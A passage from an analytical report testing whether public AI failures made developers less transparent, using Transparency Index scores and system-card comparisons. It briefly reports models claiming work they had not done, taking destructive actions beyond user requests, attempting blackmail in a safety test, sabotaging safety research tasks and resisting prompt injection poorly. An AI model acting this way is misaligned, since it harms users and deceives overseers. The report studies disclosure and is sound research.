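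Reuel and colleagues give quarterly averages. The yearly figures below are those averages weighted by the number of models. For 2025, for example, the overall figure is (14 × 0.46 + 22 × 0.28 + 11 × 0.66) ÷ 47 = 0.42. All the figures in the table were calculated for this report.

| Year | Models | All seven subjects | Bias | Sensitive content | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 |
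| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

Some of the decline may come from changes in which developers released models each year. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta reported in detail on bias for its early Llama models but mentioned it only vaguely for its latest release, and the trends at Google and Anthropic were similar. The last quarter in the data, July to September 2025, was much better than the one before it (0.66 against 0.28), though it includes only 11 models.

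The team also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models, who explained some of these choices. One said that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad" on the environment and so report nothing. Another said that bias was something "we downplay" in the current political climate. Yet interviewees also said that companies test heavily for toxic content because they fear for their reputations, so the same concern can lead companies to disclose more or less.

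Longer cards can also be hard to check. Researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula compared Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They conclude in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on private test methods or settings unavailable to the public. They found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

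The Simula team also found that the card's summary was more reassuring than some of its results. In tests by the British AI Security Institute, which Anthropic included in the card, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. It had also become worse at handling self-harm and at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about test material that had leaked into its training data, though it still disclosed more on this than OpenAI or Google. Anthropic did publish these results, so the complaint is mostly about emphasis, but few customers will read hundreds of pages to find a result that the summary plays down.

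### Tests for faults that had made the news

OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy after the flattering ChatGPT update provides the clearest case for comparing system cards before and after a failure. Mamirov and colleagues found that the GPT-5 card, published that August, within four months of the failure, included sycophancy evaluations, tests for deception and work by several outside testing organisations.

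OpenAI's rivals also reported on sycophancy, though only OpenAI had suffered the public failure. Anthropic covered the subject in its card for Claude 4 in May 2025, xAI did so for Grok 4 in August, and Google reported lower sycophancy in Gemini 3. These companies may have learned from OpenAI's failure, or they may have already been planning to report on it. Anthropic researchers had published a sycophancy test well before the ChatGPT update, and xAI used that test. It is therefore hard to attribute the new tests to the failure, even at OpenAI, although the company's promise makes the connection more plausible there.

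A test can also miss much of the fault it is named after. The sycophancy test xAI used measures whether a model changes a factual answer when the user suggests a wrong one. In one example, a user asks for an element in sodium bicarbonate and guesses nitrogen. A model could answer correctly and still flatter its users as ChatGPT had, for example by telling one that a terrible plan was brilliant.

xAI's own failure was more serious. In July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on X, the social network. xAI apologised. After releasing Grok 4 days later, it disclosed that the new model had shown related problems: when users asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Elon Musk had said. The company changed the model's standing instructions and published the details, which was a fairly prompt explanation of a specific fault.

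xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which followed, is harder to judge. It reports a new internal test for political bias. The model answers paired questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse, and another AI model judges whether the tone of the answers differs. Grok 4 scored 0.36 on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (significant bias). xAI also reported an unflattering result from a public honesty test, in which the model lied in 43% of cases.

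xAI does not mention the antisemitic posts in the model card, though it does name two faults of earlier Grok models, a willingness to help with serious crimes and a vulnerability to injected instructions. It also does not report a test for antisemitism or for praise of extremists. The political bias test is relevant to a model that looks up its owner's views, but it could miss a model that praises Hitler. xAI gives the bias and honesty results only for the version it sells to developers, not for the consumer version.

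Even so, xAI published more after the scandal than before it, since Grok 3 had no card. The company kept this up for a while. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reused an earlier test of harmful requests and reported that the new model answered 5% to 7% of them, compared with a rounded 0% for Grok 4. The company also released a coding model and reported that it was dishonest in 71.9% of cases, above the company's own limit of 50%. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticises the company for not acknowledging that it had broken its own rule. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) included tests for harmful manipulation, but a year after the scandal, the company released Grok 4.5 with no card.

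OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card describes known faults more fully than xAI's does. According to Forkast, OpenAI documented cases in which the model claimed work it had not done, took destructive actions on resources that users had not named, and did more than users had asked for. Customers need such warnings before they give a model access to their files.

### Comparison with the Index

Release documents and Index scores agree most closely on Meta, which released Llama 4 with a thin model card and no technical report, and whose Index score fell steeply. They also agree on environmental impact. Stanford HAI lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among ten companies that disclosed none of the key information on this subject in 2025, and Reuel and colleagues found that environmental reporting had declined.

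Anthropic's cards grew from a few pages of tests to hundreds, while its Index score fell from 51 to 46. Most of the new pages cover risks and the model's behaviour, which can earn only a limited number of points, and they don't make up for the points lost by saying nothing about training data and energy. OpenAI's Index score also fell, by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked it first for risk assessment because of its broad tests and its work with outside testers.

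Reuel and colleagues' scores for release documents barely changed between 2023 and 2024 (0.58 and 0.55), while the Index average rose by 21 points. Companies could give the Index team new information without improving their cards. Both measures then fell in 2025. Delays also have little effect on Index scores. Google lost only 6 points in the edition that covered Gemini 2.5, despite the complaints from Parliament.

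The scores differ most for xAI, which received 14 out of 100 in the 2025 Index. Stanford HAI stated that the company shared no information about its models' risks or how it reduced them. In the same month, Mamirov and colleagues placed xAI among the best developers, at about 80%. Their scoring favours safety tests, which make up most of xAI's model cards, and gives little weight to many of the Index's business and supply-chain questions. Timing probably also contributed, since the Index team did its first scoring in July and August 2025 and the Grok 4 model card is dated 20 August.

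## Comparing developers with and without prominent failures

Google, OpenAI and xAI all changed their release documents after failures or public criticism, but rivals without such problems often made similar changes. We can use the Index to compare score changes in both groups for the nine developers scored in both 2024 and 2025. The result depends heavily on which of the nine we count as having had a prominent failure, so we need to set the rule for that before comparing scores.

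### A rule for prominent failures

Two public monitors record AI failures, but we can't simply count their entries. The AI Incident Database covers events in which an AI system contributed to harm or near harm. According to its editors' handbook, Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), a wrong chatbot answer usually doesn't qualify if nobody relied on it. The handbook also warns that each company's total depends on current tagging practice and may change when editors clean up old records.

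The totals also include misuse by outsiders. One incident on the AI Incident Database's *Google* page, with 13 reports, is about Philippine officials who shared a fake video that someone had made with Google's video generator. Large companies with many users will collect more such entries, whatever the quality of their models. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, OpenAI (14%) and Meta (10%) have the most recorded incidents, but the developer is unknown in almost half of all cases.

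The other monitor belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, and uses OpenAI's models to identify AI incidents in news from around the world. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the system adds articles to an event for only four days, so later articles are likely to become a separate event. This seems to have happened with the images that Google's Gemini produced in February 2024, which a simple count of events would treat as two failures. The monitor has one record from 25 February, OECD's *Google Gemini AI Generates Biased and Offensive Outputs, Prompting Outrage and Feature* (2024), and another from the next day, OECD's *Google Gemini AI Faces Backlash Over Political and Racial Bias* (2024).

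This report therefore takes candidate failures from the monitors but uses news coverage to decide which were prominent. A developer had a prominent failure if its own model or chatbot behaved in a harmful or embarrassing way and at least three major news organisations reported it. The failure's date is when the coverage began. Faults that journalists or researchers found in most chatbots at once do not count, because they do not distinguish one developer from another. One such case in the AI Incident Database, with 27 reports, concerns a Russian disinformation network whose claims ten leading chatbots repeated. The database dates that incident to February 2022, when the network began operating, before most of those chatbots existed.

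The Gemini images are a clear case under this rule. When users asked for pictures of historical people, Gemini generated racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers and American Founding Fathers. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 645* lists 35 reports, including ones by the Associated Press, Reuters, the Wall Street Journal and the Guardian. The database's editors thought the main damage was to Google's reputation, so a rule based on the severity of the harm would probably have missed this failure.

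A rule based on coverage also has a weakness. Journalists' interests change, so the same fault might be front-page news one year and go unnoticed the next. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that the share of attention rises for some, falls for others and fluctuates for the rest.

### The main failures and their dates

The table places each failure in relation to the Index. A dash in the third column means the failure is listed only because of its news coverage and has no count of reports in the AI Incident Database.

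| Date | Developer and failure | Database reports | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Google: Bard gets a fact about a telescope wrong in its own advertisement | 14 | Before the 2023 edition |
| February 2023 | Microsoft: Bing's chatbot tells a reporter that it loves him | – | Before the 2023 edition |
| February 2024 | Google: Gemini's historical images | 35 | During the 2024 edition |
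| May 2024 | Google: AI search answers recommend glue on pizza | 7 | Between the 2024 and 2025 evidence |
| November 2024 | Google: Gemini tells a student to die | – | Between the 2024 and 2025 evidence |
| April 2025 | OpenAI: ChatGPT flatters its users | – | Just before the 2025 evidence |
| April 2025 | Meta: chatbots talk about sex with accounts registered to minors | – | Just before the 2025 evidence |
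| May 2025 | xAI: Grok brings up "white genocide" in unrelated replies | – | While companies wrote their reports |
| May 2025 | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 attempts blackmail in a safety test | – | While companies wrote their reports |
| July 2025 | xAI: Grok praises Hitler | – | During the first scoring |
| August 2025 | Meta: leaked rules allow chatbots to flirt with children | – | During the companies' replies |
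| August 2025 | OpenAI: parents sue over a teenager's suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT | – | During the companies' replies |
| July to September 2026 | Anthropic, Meta and Google: models enter real systems during tests | – | After the latest edition |

A fixed threshold for report counts would be a poor rule. Google's AI search answers were mocked worldwide, and the AI Incident Database's *google users* page mentions the pizza recipe. But the incident has only 7 reports, half as many as Bard's mistake about a telescope.

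The 2025 edition can reflect only some of these failures. Companies and the Index team prepared the reports in May and June 2025, and the companies replied to their draft scores in August and September. A failure in July or August could have affected a company's reply but not its original report. No published score can reflect events in 2026.

Anthropic's case is the hardest to classify. The blackmail attempt took place in a test with an invented company, and it became news because Anthropic described it in the system card for Claude 4. A developer that publishes more test results gives journalists more failures to report. If we counted such findings as public failures, more open developers would be more likely to fall in the affected group, and failures could appear to increase openness. We therefore classify Anthropic as unaffected in the main comparison and move it to the affected group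 in a later variation.

xAI clearly had prominent failures but has only one Index score. That leaves Google, Meta and OpenAI as the affected group. The unaffected group consists of AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, Mistral and Writer.

### The basic comparison

Wan and colleagues report transparency scores that show how much each of the nine developers changed. The averages, gaps and counts of combinations below were calculated for this report from those scores.

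The affected developers' scores changed by −6 (Google), −29 (Meta) and −14 (OpenAI), an average of −49 ÷ 3 = −16.3 points. The others changed by −9 (AI21 Labs), −2 (Amazon), −5 (Anthropic), +31 (IBM), −37 (Mistral) and +16 (Writer), an average of −6 ÷ 6 = −1.0. The difference-in-differences estimate is the gap between the two averages:

$$-16.3 - (-1.0) = -15.3$$

Taken at face value, this favours the secrecy hypothesis. Developers with a prominent failure lost about 15 more points than those without one.

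However, most of the gap comes from IBM and Writer, the only companies whose scores rose, which are both in the unaffected group. Without them, the unaffected group's scores fell by an average of 13.3 points (53 ÷ 4), and the gap shrinks to 3.1 points. IBM and Writer sell mainly to other businesses, which may have given them reasons to disclose more that are unrelated to avoiding scandals.

The affected group is just as uneven. Google fell 6 points, close to the average fall of 6.1 for all nine developers, while Meta fell nearly five times as much. If we exclude Meta, the other two, Google and OpenAI, fell by an average of 10.0 points, and the gap between the affected and unaffected groups is 9 points.

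### How easily could chance produce the gap?

With so few developers, a gap of 15 points could arise even if failures had no effect. A permutation test estimates how likely that is. Suppose we write the nine changes on nine cards, shuffle them, and deal three into a pile marked "affected". If failures make no difference, the real affected group is like any three cards dealt at random. We can then count how many of all the possible piles have a fall at least as large as the real group's.

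There are 84 ways to choose three developers out of nine. The real three lost 49 points between them, so we need the groups whose changes add up to −49 or less:

- Six include both Mistral and Meta. These two lost 66 points together, so the total stays low enough with any third member except IBM.
- Six include Mistral but not Meta. The other two members are OpenAI with any of AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic and Google, or AI21 Labs with either Anthropic or Google.
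- Two include Meta but not Mistral. They are Meta and OpenAI with either AI21 Labs or Google, and the second of these is the real group.

That is 14 of 84 groups, or one in six. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance would produce it less than one time in twenty, and this result is far from that.

The one-in-six figure counts only groups that scored lower than the rest, which favors the secrecy hypothesis. Failures could have pushed scores in either direction, so a fairer test also counts groups that scored at least 15.3 points higher than the rest. There are 13 of these, all containing IBM. In total, 27 of the 84 groups (32%) have a gap at least as large as the real one in either direction.

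Mistral, Meta and OpenAI had the three largest falls in score. If they had also been the three developers with prominent failures, the result would have been much clearer, because only one of the 84 possible groups of three had falls that large.

The test also treats every developer as equally likely to have had a prominent failure, and more shuffling would not fix this. These failures mostly happen to companies with popular chatbots, which may have lost points for other reasons, so even a small probability would not show that failures caused the gap.

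### Changing the groups

The choice of groups is debatable, so the table shows the same calculation for different groups. The last column gives the number of possible groups of the same size whose result is at least as bad as the real group's.

| Affected developers | Compared with | Gap in points | Groups doing as badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Meta, OpenAI | The other six | −15.3 | 14 of 84 (17%) |
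| The same three | The others without IBM and Writer | −3.1 | 13 of 35 (37%) |
| The same three | The others without Mistral | −22.5 | 2 of 56 (4%) |
| The same three | Only those that wrote their own reports | −25.3 | 2 of 35 (6%) |
| The same three and Anthropic | The other five | −13.3 | 26 of 126 (21%) |
| Meta, OpenAI | The other seven | −19.8 | 5 of 36 (14%) |
| Google, OpenAI | The other seven | −5.0 | 14 of 36 (39%) |
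| Google | The other eight | +0.1 | 5 of 9 (56%) |

The gap ranges from 25 points to zero, depending on which developers are included. Someone who wanted to show that failures make developers secretive could justify leaving out Mistral because it had switched to a closed model, and then report a result that chance would produce only 4% of the time. To show the opposite, they could leave out IBM and Writer on the grounds that both sell to businesses.

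The fourth row is the best evidence for the secrecy hypothesis. It includes only the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years, so a change in who gathered the evidence cannot explain the gap. But only four of the seven are unaffected companies, including IBM and Writer. Without those two, the gap is 10.8 points, and 2 of the 10 possible groups of three companies do as badly.

The timing of the releases supports the last row. OpenAI published the system card for its 2025 flagship, o3, on 16 April, nine days before the update that made ChatGPT flatter users. Meta had released Llama 4 earlier that month, before the stories about its chatbots and minors. Failures in late April cannot have reduced what the companies published with these models, though they could have affected what the two companies told the Index team in May and June. Of the three affected developers, only Google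 had a listed failure between the 2024 edition and the release of its 2025 flagship, and its score changed by the same amount as everyone else's.

This timing argument is limited, because a list that included smaller embarrassments would probably include earlier failures at OpenAI and Meta too, and one company is a tiny sample. But it weakens the idea that failures caused the two largest falls in the affected group. Meta's decision not to publish a technical report for Llama 4, for instance, apparently came before the scandal that is supposed to explain it.

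### The groups were already diverging

Difference-in-differences assumes that the two groups' transparency scores would have changed by the same amount if no developer had had a failure. We can't observe this directly, but we can check whether the scores changed by similar amounts before the failures.

Six of the nine developers also have scores from 2023. Between 2023 and 2024, Google, Meta and OpenAI gained 7, 6 and 1 points, an average of 4.7, while AI21 Labs, Amazon and Anthropic gained 50, 29 and 15, an average of 31.3. This 26.7-point gap opened before most of the failures that put the first three companies in the affected group. Between 2024 and 2025, the first three lost an average of 16.3 points and the other three lost an average of 5.3, a gap of only 11.0 points.

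The earlier gap is even more unusual by the permutation test. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six developers, and the three with prominent failures gained less between 2023 and 2024 than any other three. The test would therefore have given a probability of one in 20 for that period, even though most of the failures had not happened yet.

Some of the earlier gap came from low scorers catching up. AI21 Labs and Amazon had scored 25 and 12 in 2023, so they had more room to improve than Meta or OpenAI, which had scored 54 and 48. Google was also partly affected in that period, since the Gemini images appeared during the 2024 edition. Even so, the affected developers were already falling behind the others, and some of the 2025 gap may continue that trend.

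### Comparing similar companies

Pairing each affected developer with a similar unaffected one also makes the comparison fairer. Wan and colleagues calculated how often each pair of companies got the same result on an indicator in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic matched on 85 of the 100 indicators. Their 2024 scores were also close, at 49 and 51. OpenAI then lost 14 points and Anthropic lost 5, so OpenAI's drop was 9 points larger.

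Amazon is the best match for Google. Their scores matched on 82 indicators, and Google lost 6 points while Amazon lost 2. The gaps in both pairs are in the direction the secrecy hypothesis predicts, but they are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. The true gap between OpenAI and Anthropic may be larger, because Anthropic did not write its own report.

Meta has no match as close. It agreed with Amazon and Anthropic on fewer than 70 indicators each, and with Mistral, its nearest match in the unaffected group, on 73. The three companies with scores closest to Meta's 60 in 2024 were IBM (64), Writer (56) and Mistral (55). Meta's change in score since then was 60 points worse than IBM's and 45 points worse than Writer's, but 8 points better than Mistral's.

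Pairing companies by their 2025 results will tend to hide any effect of failures on disclosure, because failures that changed what a developer disclosed would also have changed which companies it resembled afterward. Pairing them by their starting scores avoids this problem, but those scores give little information about which matters a company disclosed.

### Four awkward cases

Mistral lost more points than any other developer, though it apparently had no failure of its own on the scale of those in the list. The closest was an incident in which search engines indexed conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral's chatbot and several others. The AI Incident Database has only 5 reports on it. The database dates the incident to 31 July 2025, after the Index team had prepared Mistral's report, so it can't explain the fall in Mistral's score.

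Moving Mistral into the affected group would widen the gap to 27.7 points, and only 2 of the 126 possible groups of four would do as badly. But its low score would be our only real reason for moving it, so the result would look more convincing than it is. Mistral is more useful in the unaffected group, where it shows that a developer can become much less open without a scandal. Its switch to a closed model better explains its low score, and a similar commercial decision may also explain some of the decline at Meta and OpenAI.

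Google's score rose by 7 points in the edition that coincided with the controversy over Gemini's images. Companies submitted their reports in February 2024 and replied to their draft scores in April (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, 2024). Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February, and Raghavan, a senior executive, apologised the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google therefore had time to respond to the criticism in its April reply, either by disclosing more or by becoming more cautious.

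Google's score rose by 7 points, while the other seven developers with earlier scores gained an average of 144 ÷ 7 = 20.6, so the rise doesn't support the openness hypothesis. The 13.6-point shortfall isn't evidence of an effect either, because Meta and OpenAI gained even less, making Google's gain the third smallest of the eight. Google had also changed its flagship model, and the images that caused the scandal came from a different model, Imagen 2. Google's score could therefore have risen or fallen for reasons unrelated to the scandal.

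xAI had two of the most notorious failures on the list, both within three months in 2025, but it can't enter the comparison because it has no earlier score. Even a later edition would be a poor test of secrecy at xAI, because a company with 14 points can't lose more than 14. Meta lost twice that in one year. There would be plenty of room to detect an increase in openness, so the company's future scores could support one hypothesis much more easily than the other.

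Microsoft has a score for 2024 but none for 2025, when it declined to take part. Bommasani and colleagues rank it between IBM and Meta in 2024, so its score that year was between 60 and 64. That score measured Microsoft's openness about Phi-2, a small model with open weights, and not about GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the Bing chatbot that had embarrassed Microsoft in 2023.

Including Microsoft could still move the estimated gap between the groups by about 5 points either way. The companies that did not write their own reports in 2025 averaged 25 points. If Microsoft had scored the same, it would have lost about 37 points. The gap would then widen from 15.3 to 20.5 points if Microsoft were counted as affected because of Bing, or narrow to 10.2 if it were counted as unaffected because the Bing episode was over before its first score. Nine other companies that the team contacted in 2025 also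 have no score for that year.

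## Competition, commercialization, lawsuits and disclosure laws as explanations

Google, Meta and OpenAI had prominent failures, but they also compete at the frontier of AI, run some of the world's most popular chatbots and face copyright suits. Any of these last three could make a developer secretive even without a public failure. The rival explanations predict less disclosure on somewhat different subjects and at different companies, and the Index reports are detailed enough to check some of those predictions.

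### Competition

A developer that discloses its training data, its computing power and the design of its model tells its rivals what to copy. If competition causes secrecy, developers should hide these details more than any others, the makers of the most advanced models should hide the most, and a public failure should have little effect on what developers disclose.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, attributed the missing details about how the model was built to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Three years earlier, the company had published the size of GPT-3 and the mix of its training data. OpenAI was fairly open about GPT-4's faults, and released a system card with the report that described harmful answers from early versions. This weakens the suspicion that it withheld details partly out of embarrassment over Bing's chatbot,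 which ran on an early version of GPT-4 and had told a reporter a month earlier that it loved him. OpenAI still disclosed little about training data in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, where it described the data for o3 in one general sentence and Stanford CRFM gave it no point.

Anthropic answered 27 times that information was proprietary, and those answers follow the same pattern. None concerns risks, safeguards or incidents. By this report's count of the entries in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, 12 concern training data and 8 concern computing power, energy and related matters. The other 7 cover training code, cost, architecture, the model's speed and weights, plans for future models and the numerical precision at which Anthropic runs the model.

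Elsewhere Anthropic gave other reasons, saying that an organisation chart could endanger employees who do sensitive work and that it keeps some risk tests private because they contain dangerous information or might leak into training data. It also questioned the relevance of some indicators. It wrote that naming the sources of licensed data "does not necessarily make the development more responsible", and that it did not see clearly how a list of the main products built on Claude related to AI safety. Anthropic apparently thinks it owes the public more information about safety than about its business. A company with that view would withhold much the same information as one that feared its rivals.

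Google is more specific about the danger from competitors. According to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, the company argues that exact figures for computing power, combined with the model's size, architecture and data, would reveal its approach and help others to reverse-engineer it. It also argues that publishing the model's cost would expose its research investments and product plans. For training data, Google mostly cites security, since an attacker who knows the sources could plant harmful material in them (data poisoning). That is a reasonable argument for withholding a list of sources, but a much weaker one for withholding the total amount of data or the mix of languages. For those two indicators, Google answered only that it does not disclose them.

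A company's stated reasons are weak evidence alone, since no company would write that it was hiding from critics. Transparency scores are harder to shape to fit an explanation. In 2025, developers earned on average 27% of the upstream points (9.2 of 34), 46% of the model points and 49% of the downstream points (percentages calculated for this report). Wan and colleagues found that developers disclosed least about computing power for the models that outsiders believe used the most. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, which help to sell their models, but only four published risk tests at release.

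Competition does not explain everything, though. DeepSeek competes with the leading American developers, yet it met four of the nine indicators on computing, more than any company except IBM and Writer. Mistral and Midjourney met no upstream indicators, although neither is among the biggest spenders on computing. Competition also existed before 2025, so it can explain a fall in scores that year only if it grew or companies began to respond to it differently. Wan and colleagues suggest that huge investments in computing may have led companies to see it as their main advantage. This is plausible, but nobody has a yearly measure of competitive pressure to compare with the scores.

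### From research to business

Wan and colleagues connect the lost disclosures to AI's shift from a research discipline to a commercial market. Researchers earn credit by publishing enough detail for others to repeat their work, while a product team gains little from doing so and has a launch to prepare. If this explanation is right, companies will drop technical reports and descriptions of training but keep the documents their customers and lawyers need.

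The 2025 scores largely fit these explanations. Every company publishes terms of use, which help it defend itself in court, and a change log, which helps customers adapt to new versions. The average score for safeguards around the model, such as advice to other developers on blocking attacks, was 75%. But only about half the companies describe the stages of training and their aims, fewer than in earlier editions.

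Commercialization does not always reduce disclosure, however, and its effect depends largely on who the customers are. Wan and colleagues classify developers by whether they offer a consumer app, direct access for other companies' software, or both. We calculated the averages below from the published scores.

| Main customers | Developers | Average score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM, Writer | 68.0 |
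| Both | Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | 30.3 |
| Consumers | Meta, Midjourney | 22.5 |

A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on that model's risks, so it has reason to ask how the model was trained and tested. IBM advertises to such customers by pointing out that some models were trained on pirated data. Few people choose a chatbot based on its training data. Selling to businesses does not guarantee a high transparency score, however, since Amazon does so and scored 39 points.

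Differences in business model are a serious problem for the comparison of developers with and without failures. The three affected developers all have chatbots for the general public. None of the four that sell mainly to businesses had a prominent failure in the period, probably in part because few journalists or teenagers chat with models like IBM's Granite. To separate the effect of a failure from the effect of the business model, we would want an enterprise seller that had suffered a scandal, but the data don't include one.

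The next best option is to compare only the five developers that offer consumer apps. Between 2024 and 2025, the scores of Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had public failures, fell by an average of 16.3 points, while those of Anthropic and Mistral, which did not, fell by an average of 21.0. The three developers with failures therefore did 4.7 points better than the other two, whereas they did 15.3 points worse than the average of all six unaffected developers. Mistral alone causes this reversal, since the three did 11.3 points worse than Anthropic. Two companies make a very poor comparison group, but the 15.3-point gap may well reflect who the developers' customers are rather than their public failures.

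The business model did not always matter so much. In 2024, the four enterprise sellers averaged 59.0 points and the other five developers scored in both years averaged 52.4, a gap of 6.6. A year later the averages were 68.0 and 34.2, a gap of 33.8. IBM's 95 accounts for some of this, but without IBM the gap still grew from 4.9 to 24.8 points. (All these figures were calculated for this report.)

The gap between enterprise and consumer companies grew fivefold in a year, so a lasting difference between the two kinds of business cannot by itself explain it. Perhaps business customers began to ask harder questions just as the consumer companies lost their research habits. The new indicators may also have suited enterprise sellers. A developer that states it has no data on its largest business users or the main outside products built on its model can now earn the points for those indicators. A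 company whose customers run the model on their own machines can often say this truthfully, but OpenAI or Google could not easily do so for its own service.

### Copyright suits

Copyright holders have sued several developers for training models on books, articles and images without permission. Anthropic settled one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion in 2025. Wan and colleagues list such lawsuits among the reasons for secrecy. If this explanation is right, developers should be especially secretive about their data, but not about computing power or energy.

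Developers do disclose least about their data. On the five indicators for the size, languages, subjects, accessibility and reproducibility of the training data, they averaged 15%, the lowest result for any major group of indicators, and eight companies met none of the five. But they also averaged only 26% on computing, where copyright is not at stake. The timing also weakens the lawsuit explanation, because OpenAI withheld its training data in the GPT-4 report nine months before the New York Times sued it.

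The answers on particular kinds of data are more informative. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed the names of their web crawlers and how websites can opt out. These disclosures do a company little harm, because website owners can usually see a crawler's visits anyway and an opt-out helps the company argue that it respects copyright. By contrast, only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, even though the press has reported widely on such deals. A company's contracts might forbid it to name these sources, or it might not want rivals to know its suppliers. Copyright suits are a less obvious reason to hide material a company has paid for, but a plaintiff could use a list of paid licences to argue that the company should have paid for everything else.

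Neither Anthropic nor Google mentions copyright suits in its answers on training data. This is only weak evidence that fear of being sued did not affect what they disclosed, because a company that admitted withholding its sources for that reason would make a suit more likely.

Copyright suits are a confounder, because copyright holders sue whether or not a chatbot has failed publicly. But a suit over a suicide or a dangerous answer usually follows a failure, and if the developer then publishes fewer risk tests, the failure has caused the secrecy through the lawsuit. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could increase a company's liability to customers whom those risks harm. A developer that disclosed less for this reason would fit the secrecy hypothesis, much like the companies that issued fewer forecasts after the shareholder suits that Rogers and Van Buskirk studied. The main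 suit of this kind on the list of failures, over a teenager's conversations with ChatGPT, came in August 2025, too late to explain what OpenAI published about o3.

### Who stopped taking part

The share of contacted companies that wrote reports for the Index fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. If failures make companies secretive, the companies that had failures should have dropped out first, because declining to take part is the easiest way to avoid answering the Index's 100 questions.

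Of the 11 former participants that clearly received a second invitation, seven wrote reports again, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. With so few companies, the return of all three could be chance. Three companies picked at random from the 11 would all be returning participants in 35 of 165 cases, or 21% (calculated for this report). But their return does not support the secrecy hypothesis.

xAI's absence doesn't show that scandals make developers more secretive either. The company faced two scandals in 2025, but it had already failed to write a report in 2024, and the team sent its 2025 invitations in late April, before Grok's remarks about "white genocide".

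The companies' reasons for declining, such as a lack of staff time, fit commercialization better. The claim that this kind of transparency does not suit companies that sell to other businesses is hard to accept as a general rule, since four of the seven companies that took part sell mainly to businesses. All three affected developers may also have kept taking part because they belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Wan and colleagues note that the Forum's five members in the Index all finished in the middle of the ranking, and suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low place but gain little from a high one. A company with that aim would keep writing reports after a scandal but disclose only enough to avoid a very low place.

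### Does the secrecy concern the right subjects?

We can test these explanations by looking at what developers withhold, since each cause should affect different subjects. Developers made secretive by failures should withhold information about risks, safeguards and incidents, which critics raise after a scandal, whereas those made secretive by competition should withhold information about data, computing and architecture.

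Wan and colleagues name 13 disclosures, by this report's count, that companies made in 2024 but not in 2025. Nine concern data, computing, energy or training methods, as would be expected if competition were the cause. Two others, Amazon's policy on new versions and Mistral's open weights, do not clearly fit either cause. The remaining two concern conduct and safeguards: Meta's list of content its model should avoid and OpenAI's account of how it enforces its usage policies.

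So the only two losses on subjects relevant to the secrecy hypothesis occurred at companies with prominent failures. This is the best evidence for the hypothesis in the subject-matter test, but it is weak. The examples are only illustrations, both models came out before the failures, and OpenAI's omission concerned people who misuse its models, whereas its failure involved a model misbehaving with ordinary users.

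The 2025 scores cover far more disclosures, but they measure how much companies withhold, not what companies stopped publishing. The table uses 30 indicators on how a developer built its model (data acquisition, data properties, computing and basic information about the model) and 22 on risks, safeguards and monitoring. The numbers were converted for this report from the percentages in Wan and colleagues.

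| Developers | How the model was built (of 30) | Risks, safeguards and monitoring (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 11 |
| Meta | 10 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 17 |
| Average of these three | 5.3 (18%) | 11.7 (53%) |
| Average of the six without failures | 12.3 (41%) | 15.0 (68%) |
| Average of the six, without IBM and Writer | 5.8 (19%) | 13.5 (61%) |

OpenAI's row is the most striking because it shows the opposite of what the secrecy hypothesis predicts. The company withholds nearly everything about how it built o3 but discloses most of the information the Index covers on risks and safeguards.

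The group averages are less clear. The three developers with failures score 23 percentage points lower than the six unaffected developers on how they built their models and 15 points lower on risks and safeguards. The explanations based on competition and the business model predict that the first gap will be larger, and the secrecy hypothesis predicts that the second will be. But without IBM and Writer, the first gap almost vanishes, while the second is still 8 points. That remaining gap is entirely due to Meta, since Google and OpenAI average 14.0 on risks and safeguards, slightly more than the 13.5 of the other four unaffected developers. Meta is also the only one of the three that disclosed a larger share of the indicators on how it built its model than of those on risks, and because its model was open-weight, it had less of its design left to hide.

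On balance, the subjects suggest that competition and commercialization are the main reasons for large developers' secrecy. Meta is the exception, but a scandal is still a poor explanation for its secrecy because the scandal came after Llama 4.

The test cannot distinguish the causes when the same disclosure can help both a rival and a plaintiff. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, both lawyers and competitors will want to know what data it was trained on. Training methods are just as sensitive. OpenAI traced ChatGPT's flattery partly to a new training signal, so it could not fully explain the failure without revealing something about how it trains its models. If OpenAI had kept quiet about that signal, we could not have told whether it was protecting its reputation or its methods.

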